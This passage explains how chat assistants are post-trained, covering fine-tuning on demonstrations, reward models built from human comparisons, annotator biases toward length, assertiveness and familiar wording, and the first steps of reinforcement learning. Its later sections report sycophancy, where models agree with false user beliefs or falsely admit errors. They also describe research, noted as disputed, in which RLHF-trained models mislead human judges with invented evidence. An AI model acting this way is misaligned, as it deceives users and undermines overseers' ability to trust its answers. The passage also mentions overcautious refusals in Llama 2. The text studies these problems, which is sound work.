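Ouyang and colleagues made up for some of this by training for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The validation loss, which is the same loss computed on demonstrations kept out of training, began to get worse after one epoch. That is normally a sign that a model is memorising its examples and that training should stop. But people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving, and so did the reward model's scores, so the researchers chose their final fine-tuned models by reward-model score instead of validation loss.

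The mismatch likely arises because the loss depends on exact words. After many passes, the model assigns very high probability to certain phrasings. When the writer of a held-out answer phrases something differently, the loss jumps, even if the model would have written a good answer.

Contractors preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had the best preamble the researchers could find. Reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned models. It started from separate copies that had trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

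### How ChatGPT's trainers wrote both sides

Most chats continue after the first answer. A child who has heard about the moon landing may ask "How did they get home?", and the assistant has to work out who "they" are. OpenAI (2022) said when it announced ChatGPT that human trainers had written whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The trainers could see a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT demonstrations, converted into dialogue format.

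The same loss works for conversations with several turns. Each of the assistant's turns can serve as an answer, with everything before it as the prompt, so a conversation with five replies supplies five demonstrations.

The suggestions presumably saved time, but they meant that some of the "human" text began as a model's draft. A hurried trainer could have let through a mistake that sounded right.

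Having trainers write both the user's messages and the replies may also have made ChatGPT less likely to ask clarifying questions. OpenAI said that ChatGPT should ideally ask one when a request is ambiguous, but that it usually guessed what the user meant. Trainers who have just written the user's message already know what it means, so they have little reason to write a reply asking about it. OpenAI did not give this explanation.

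### Llama 2's smaller, checked set

Meta's researchers started with publicly available instruction data, but found much of it too uniform and too poor in quality to train a chat assistant. They set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors for a much smaller number of carefully written ones. According to *Llama 2*, this notably improved results, and the researchers stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. LIMA, a model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, had already suggested that a small set of good examples could be enough.

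The annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. In one published example, the prompt is a request for a poem to help memorise the first ten elements of the periodic table, and the answer has a line for each element. In another, the prompt is a request for a brutal roast full of swearing, and the annotator politely refuses and offers constructive feedback instead. Meta was using demonstrations like this to teach refusals. OpenAI had put off teaching refusals when it told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first. Meta's researchers admit that their safety training, which included these demonstrations, sometimes made the models overcautious.

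They also used demonstrations to fill particular gaps. To teach the model about time, they collected 1,000 examples tied to dates, such as "How long ago did Barack Obama become president?" Each example included the date the user was supposed to be asking, since the right answer depends on it.

Data from different vendors and annotation platforms could produce markedly different models, which was one reason Meta's researchers had to check the data they bought carefully. They examined 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with those from their fine-tuned model, and found that the model's answers were often about as good. They concluded that their annotators should spend less time writing answers and more time comparing them.

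This is weak evidence for such a large decision. The sample was small, "often competitive" is not a rate, and the researchers don't say that they hid which answers came from the model. Still, if the model already writes about as well as the annotators, one would expect it to learn little about writing from another thousand of their answers.

### When the writer knows more than the model

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the model sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. One reason it gave was that people write demonstrations based on their own knowledge, while the ideal answer depends on what the model knows.

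The experiments in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) include a question about where a place called Benedict is. The correct answer in the paper's data is Hubbard County. The base model guessed Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. A contractor who knew the answer, or looked it up, would rightly write "Hubbard County", but the best answer for the model to give would have been that it didn't know. Training on the contractor's answer might teach the model this one fact, but it might also teach it to answer questions about unfamiliar places with a confident place name.

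Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made the general argument earlier. Let $h$ stand for something the writer knows and the model doesn't. The model can't see $h$, so the best it can do to predict the writer's answer $y$ is to average over the possibilities:

$$P(y) = \sum_h P(y \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing an answer from this distribution means guessing a value for $h$ and then writing as if one had checked it. A model that imitates the writer perfectly will therefore state its guesses with the writer's confidence, and nothing in the output will show that they are guesses. In theory the developer could put everything the writer knows into the prompt, but people rely on too much unstated knowledge for that to be practical. Gao also expected the problem to persist in much more capable models, because the training objective does not train them to match their confidence to their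 knowledge.

The argument also works in reverse. If the model knows more than the writer, perfect imitation means acting as if it didn't.

### Testing whether new facts cause hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues ran a controlled test with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short factual questions drawn from a public database, and began by finding out which answers the model already knew. For every question they made ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They sorted the questions into four groups:

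- Highly known (24% of questions): the model's most likely answer was right with all ten prompts.
- Maybe known (23%): it was right with some of them.
- Weakly known (17%): it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size that differed in their share of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent when each training set contained facts from only one group. "Early" means training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs.

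| Training examples | All questions, early | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. In mixed training sets, test accuracy fell roughly linearly, by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned. Learning known facts raised accuracy by nearly as much.

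The harm also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, fine-tuning the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned, in general, to give answers it has no basis for.

They also tried replacing the answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know". These questions made up half the training set. With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without this change, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Most users would probably accept that trade, though not for every purpose.

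This experiment tested only one model on one-line answers, but it raises a doubt about InstructGPT's 16 epochs, because the harm began sooner than that. The extra passes that improved people's ratings may also have taught the model facts it had no basis for, and a contractor who didn't check the facts wouldn't have noticed. Llama 2-Chat trained on its demonstrations for only two epochs. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its later Llama 3 models to what those models had learned in pretraining.

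### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts that the models had known well rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the unknown facts were left out of the training.

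Their explanation differs from Gao's. They suspected that new facts overwrite old ones that the network stores in a similar way, and tested this by teaching the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. If the model were instead learning a habit of confident answering, both kinds of name should do the same damage. After a million new facts, training on realistic names had lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and training on codes by at most 4. Names that were part code and part city fell in between, and accuracy dropped more when the base model's internal representation of them was closer to that of real cities.

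This is good evidence that forgetting causes many of the errors, but it doesn't refute Gao's argument, which is mainly about questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer that question correctly before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Kang and others, who found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses in its training data to questions it hadn't known. If contractors answered those training questions confidently, the model will answer unfamiliar ones confidently too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes earlier research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Forgetting and imitation probably both contribute to the errors.

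Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting by freezing a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then penalising the model in later training for drifting from the copy's predictions. This penalty is similar to the KL penalty in RLHF. The loss of old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. In a more realistic test on 15,000 instructions, the model fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 with the penalty. But ordinary fine-tuning left the model only 2.6 points below the base model, so the problem may be milder in practice than in the laboratory.

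### Removing what the model doesn't know

Those experiments used short questions or model-written answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 prompts and answers that volunteers and other contributors had written for the Open Assistant project. They split every answer into separate claims, asked a small base model (Qwen3-4B-Base) several questions about each one, and kept the claim only if the model could recall it consistently. About 21% of the factual claims failed this test. A second model then rewrote the answers without the failed claims, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little was left.

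They fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. A fact-checking system could support 36% of the first copy's claims and 56% of the second's. The second copy made roughly 2,000 unsupported claims, down from 9,000, but also fewer supported ones, about 2,600 instead of 5,100. It refused 252 times, compared with 4 for the first copy. Training on the rewritten answers had mainly made the model more cautious. Nearly all its refusals were for people the first copy had made things up about, but it also turned down some harmless requests, many of them for creative writing.

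A larger set of ordinary training data didn't solve the problem. When a copy of the model was trained on Tülu 3, a far larger public dataset, only 34% of its biographical claims were supported.

In a stricter comparison, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and changed only the share of known claims in the answers. When all the claims were known, 52% of the claims in the resulting biographies had support, compared with 39% when half or none were known. Gekhman and colleagues had found that harm grew steadily with the share of unknown facts, whereas here answers with 50% known claims worked no better than answers with none. The test covered one small model, and the answers also differed somewhat in length, so it doesn't establish which pattern is typical. If Becker and colleagues' pattern holds, a developer would have to remove almost all the unknown claims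 to see any benefit. That is expensive, and the developer would have to repeat the work for each new base model, because which claims are known differs between models.

### What good answers cost

Demonstrations cost little to write when they were typically 18 tokens long, but a legal memo or a working program costs much more. Some specialists now earn $100 an hour. At that rate, an answer that takes two hours costs $200, and a fine-tuning set the size of Llama 2's would cost about $5.5 million, not including the cost of checking the answers.

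Money doesn't remove the limit set by the writers' skill. *Llama 2* argues that a model trained on demonstrations can't write better than the best annotators, and that it also learns from their worst work, because the loss treats every answer as equally worth copying. The paper doesn't measure the first claim. A fine-tuned model may well beat the average annotator, since it was trained on far more text than any of them has read and their individual mistakes partly cancel out, but the loss doesn't push it to do better than the demonstrations.

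Meta's researchers mostly favoured demonstrations at first, because a written answer carries more information than a choice between two answers. They changed their minds partly because people can recognise a better answer than they could write. By the end, they had collected about 1.4 million comparisons, more than fifty for every demonstration.

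## Comparisons and the reward model trained on them

Comparing two answers is easier than writing one. A contractor who explains the moon landing to a six-year-old has to decide what to leave out and find words a small child knows, but choosing the better of two finished explanations mostly means reading them. Even a contractor who writes dull poems can pick the livelier of two. Comparing is also easier than scoring. Two contractors might give the same answer a 6 and an 8 out of ten and still agree that it is better than the alternative.

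A single comparison contains little information and covers only the answers the contractor was shown. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the language model produces, including answers no contractor has seen. The reward model provides this score by predicting which answers contractors would choose.

### Turning choices into scores

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took one that they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations and removed its last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token. They then trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Contractors never supply this number. The training program has to infer it from their choices, using a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the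 same prompt, the Bradley-Terry assumption is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any gap between scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is small if the model gave the contractor's choice a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

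Suppose a contractor sees two answers to "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old". Answer A is "People flew to the moon in a big rocket. They walked around, picked up some rocks and came home." Answer B is "In 1969 the Apollo 11 lunar module descended from orbit to the Sea of Tranquility." An untrained reward model might score either answer higher, but after some training it gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a probability of 0.73 that the contractor will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chooses A and 1.31 if the contractor chooses B.

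| Gap in favour of A | Predicted chance of A | Loss if A wins | Loss if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

After each comparison, the training program adjusts the network to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The strength of the adjustment is one minus the probability the model had given to that choice. When A scores 1 point higher than B, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, so a vote for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If 73% of contractors choose A, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 1. The scores therefore reflect how often people prefer an answer, at least where there is enough data.

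Bai and colleagues compared reward models' predicted probabilities with crowdworkers' choices. The probabilities matched the choices very closely for models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a constant that made the contractors' own demonstrations average zero.

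The assumption also places all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats a third answer, C, 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. But real preferences can be circular. People might prefer A to B because it is simpler, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is funnier. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern, so the reward model's scores can only approximate it.

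### InstructGPT's rankings

OpenAI's contractors ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of 4 answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so the whole set contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ranking takes much less work per pair than judging pairs one at a time, because the contractor has to read each answer only once or twice. However, a ranking can't record circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so this format hides any that a contractor might have.

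The 36 pairs from one ranking are not 36 independent pieces of evidence. Each of the nine answers appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model met the same answers again and again during a single pass through the data, and it began to memorise them. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses:

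$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, and the sum runs over every pair in which the contractor ranked $y_w$ above $y_l$. All the pairs from one prompt now contribute to the same update, and a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. Training is also faster, because the network processes each answer once instead of once per comparison. The reward model also became much more accurate on new comparisons.

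The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion. The smaller size saved a lot of computing, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Anthropic trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with model size and the amount of data.

### How often contractors agree

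InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues considered this agreement quite high for such a complex task. The second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so carelessness can't explain all the disagreement. Anthropic's lightly vetted crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers less often, about 63% of the time.

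Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns the tastes of particular people. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in their training set and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other contractors too, though all the contractors had passed the same screening test.

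The numbers allow two quite different readings of how good the reward model was, so they don't establish that it was about as good as a human judge. Suppose that every pair is equally difficult and that each contractor picks the better answer with the same probability $p$. Two contractors agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 72.6% then means that $p$ is about 0.84, and a perfect reward model would predict 84% of the contractors' choices. InstructGPT's reward model would be 11 points short of that.

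Suppose instead that the contractors are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree 72.6% of the time, but no model could predict more than 72.6% of their choices, so InstructGPT's reward model would already be close to the best possible. The truth is presumably somewhere between these two cases. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy drops when both answers are good, which suggests that contractors are almost evenly split on many of the remaining pairs.

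Preference ratings become more reliable when more people are asked. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), an experiment comparing preferences for text and audio, measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that every rater gives the same ratings. A single rater of text scored 0.24, which counts as poor. Moderate reliability would take about three times as much annotation, and good reliability about nine times as much.

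### Errors and differences of taste

Some disagreements between contractors come from errors. A contractor might prefer an answer that tells the child all three Apollo 11 astronauts walked on the moon, not noticing that only two did, and would probably choose differently after looking it up. Other disagreements would remain even after careful checking, because contractors want different things from an answer. One might want it to describe the roar of the rocket, while another might think a six-year-old needs two plain sentences.

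The reward model can't distinguish differences in taste from mistakes. If 70% of contractors choose the plain answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, whether the other 30% like drama or clicked the wrong button.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, lists several ways to handle disagreement, such as estimating how reliable each rater is, writing clearer guidelines and asking for reasons along with rankings. Reasons are probably the most useful for telling errors from tastes, since "I thought all three walked on the moon" and "I like a bit of drama" call for different treatment. Reliability estimates can make a contractor with unusual taste look careless. The survey also points out that groups of experts can disagree with each other, so hiring experts doesn't remove the problem.

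Training a model to get the highest score serves people with minority tastes badly. The gap of 0.85 correctly reflects that three in ten people prefer the livelier answer, but a model that only maximises the score will give everyone the plain one, and would do so even if the split were 51 to 49. The reward model has no information about who is asking unless the prompt mentions a taste for drama.

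Binary choices also leave out how much people care. If seven of ten contractors slightly prefer one joke and the other three find it insulting, the reward model is trained on a 70% preference, as before. Anthropic asked crowdworkers how strong their preferences were, but Bai and colleagues used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

### Longer answers

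Averaging across contractors can't remove a habit they all share, and the simplest such habit is a preference for longer answers. Longer answers are often more informative, so the preference isn't always a mistake, but it could easily be one for the moon-landing prompt.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, software generated a good and a bad answer by giving a language model different prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. To separate the effect of length, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward model's score improved within each group.

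| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score improvement not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Only the WebGPT figures come from people hired to compare answers, and those people favoured longer answers only slightly. The reward model exaggerated this preference. Its scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and it was only about six percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues tracked its training to find out why. It learned little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs it predicted confidently, the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually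 picked the longer answer.

They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the language model only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, an AI judge preferred the resulting answers to those of the fine-tuned starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the real one. A bias toward long answers in the judge would not fully explain these results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text, but the judge preferred it only about half the time.

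The remedies they tried had mixed results:

- Balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked well on Stack. The trained model wrote shorter answers than before, and the judge preferred them to the standard model's 57% of the time. On WebGPT it left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance. On RLCD the scores still tracked length.
- Subtracting a penalty for length during reinforcement learning made training fail on two of the datasets. On the third it shortened the answers, but the judge preferred the standard model's.
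- Adding pairs in which the rejected answer belonged to a different prompt roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT without hurting accuracy, and it reduced the correlation on the others. The trained models' answers were still generally longer than at the start.

AI judges also prefer longer answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists this preference among their known faults and mentions length-controlled scoring as the standard correction. The correction makes comparisons between finished models fairer, but a reward model trained on uncorrected choices would still favour longer answers.

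*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on models' answers, warns that style, speed and the first few lines of an answer can also influence votes. The effect of style is hard to separate from what users really prefer, since a well-laid-out answer may be more useful.

### Assertive answers

Confident wording affects contractors' judgement of facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models the same kinds of request, with a hidden instruction to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Some crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and others scored the answers overall. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, with at least one factual error.

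| Tone | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking of the answers by number of errors was the reverse of the correct one. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marking was not entirely neutral, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

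The crowdworkers had little time to do better. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned £0.60 for looking for several kinds of error in two answers. At the typical pay of just over £13 an hour, £0.60 covers less than three minutes of work.

Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say it's unclear whether assertiveness raises the scores or good answers may come across as more assertive. In a separate experiment, they found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score far more than getting a fact wrong.

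Telling people what to look for changes their scores somewhat. When crowdworkers checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, the score depended more on those errors, which is one reason to use rubrics. But a checklist can't help with an error the contractor doesn't notice, and people's overall impression of an answer affects which errors they mark. When the researchers mixed in answers to a different prompt, crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though an answer's accuracy doesn't depend on which prompt it's paired with.

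Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained, well-motivated annotators, or carefully averaging the judgments of several annotators, but they tested neither remedy. They did find that Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 at the same level of quality, so assertiveness can vary without a change in quality. Instructions to contractors can also make a model too hesitant, as may have happened when OpenAI told contractors to reward uncertainty and InstructGPT became evasive about the pumpkin.

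### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

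To see whether human choices encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points.

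A small preference can still matter when a false answer is well written. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that agreed with them, using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. They used the reward model from Claude 2's training to compare these sycophantic answers with true ones. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if the correction explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

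Crowdworkers who saw the same kinds of answers also mostly preferred the correction that came with an explanation, and they too became less reliable on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and did not hold the false beliefs, so they erred because they couldn't tell which answer was true, not because they enjoyed being agreed with. The test was deliberately harsh, since ordinary models don't write 4,096 drafts to find the most persuasive falsehood.

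Sharma and colleagues tested a remedy that required no new data. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then picked truthful answers more often, but still fell well short of an ideal judge. The researchers also suggest combining the judgements of more people and giving contractors help with evaluation.

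Newer work finds that the human preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than the early discussion suggested. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used an AI grader on three datasets to measure how strongly answers agreed with users' claims and whether those claims were valid. HH-RLHF contains choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment choices by annotators in five countries.

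| Preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less | 10.6 points | 8.6 points | 1.5 points |

Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as correct factual claims. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken moral claims, which might include an unfair view of a quarrel with a friend, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the result depends on who makes the choices and what the developer asks them to judge. The datasets also contain different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the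 instructions.

Their result doesn't rule out human feedback as a partial cause. If users are right in most of the training examples, a reward model can learn to favor agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. They therefore recommend using more representative annotators and checking that the data includes enough cases where the user needs correcting.

Sycophancy persists in language models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven families of models in which a simple statement of opinion led the model to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average. It also cites evidence that people trust sycophantic models more and consider them less biased. This helps explain why training on ordinary users' ratings can be risky, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

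### Familiar wording

People also tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse, where a post-trained model gives nearly the same answer every time someone asks for, say, a joke. They studied nearly 7,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. According to Analytics Vidhya's account of the paper, annotators preferred the more typical answer about 17 to 19% more often, even when the two were equally correct.

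Zhang and colleagues write the reward that people express as the sum of an answer's real quality and a bonus for typicality:

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability a reference model assigns to the answer, and $\alpha$ measures the strength of the bias. With a made-up $\alpha$ of 0.5, if two moon-landing answers are equally good but one is ten times as probable, the more probable one gets a bonus of $0.5 \times \log 10$, or 1.15, over the other. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, contractors would choose it about 76% of the time. Training on such choices further raises the probability of answers that were already common.

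Some of this preference is reasonable. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, improbable text is often defective, and the quality of generated text is lower when its probability is very high or very low. A strange explanation of the moon landing is more likely to be confusing than original. Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't remove the bias, since these judges also favour text they can easily predict.

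Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that does not change the reward model. A user asks the language model for several answers together with their probabilities, which gives more variety than asking for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this with asking for all the answers at once without probabilities. In one test with up to 100 answers per question, asking for probabilities gave slightly better coverage with a small Llama model (93.8% against 92.4%) and worse coverage with GPT-4o (87.2% against 92.8%). Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking for many answers together.

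### Errors that look right

Bai and colleagues expected that methods other than pure human feedback might be better for training honesty, partly because many sources of truth don't depend on anyone's judgement. A program can test whether a link works, so it could catch the broken web addresses that Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred. It is harder to check whether a working page supports the claim beside it.

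The reward model had trouble with answers that merely looked well informed. On a set of test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose correctly 86% of the time, above a reported human average of 75%, but it was confidently wrong on a few. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation, supposedly from a government website, that put the total number of electors at 270. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent answer. This may be partly because researchers wrote both answers, while the reward model had been trained only on text written by models.

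Reinforcement learning could make such errors more common, since it rewards answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether it also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five experienced readers from Upwork judged the answers about passages, with three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests.

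After training, the share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the experiment, though the answers were barely more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after. With a more general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, that share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote programs that passed the simple tests the students tried.

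These results are now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' rates after training are therefore poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. The rates before training are less affected, since they mainly measure the judgment of the readers, who accepted more than four in ten wrong answers under time pressure.

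Casper and others (2023) argue that learning from human feedback faces fundamental difficulties, including the limits of the people who give it. One proposed remedy is to give contractors an AI assistant that points out possible faults in an answer before they choose. If the assistant writes that there are 538 electors, the contractor has a specific claim to look up. But the assistant can also mislead contractors, because they still have to tell real faults from invented ones.

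Using expert raters and giving raters more time are more conventional remedies. Groups of three to five people produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading test without a time limit, so people could evidently answer the questions when given more than three minutes.

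## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

A reward model can score an answer to any prompt, so reinforcement learning can use its scores to improve the language model without further work from contractors. For this stage of InstructGPT's training, OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human answers or rankings.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is again "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old". The policy starts as a copy of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and one step of training goes like this:

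1. The training program picks the prompt at random from the set.
2. The policy generates an answer, drawing one token at a time, so it would probably write something different on another try.
3. The reward model takes the prompt and the answer and outputs a score.
4. The program works out how much more probable the answer has become since reinforcement learning began, and subtracts a KL penalty from the score.
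5. The program adjusts the policy's parameters. The answer becomes more probable if its net reward was better than expected, and less probable if it was worse.

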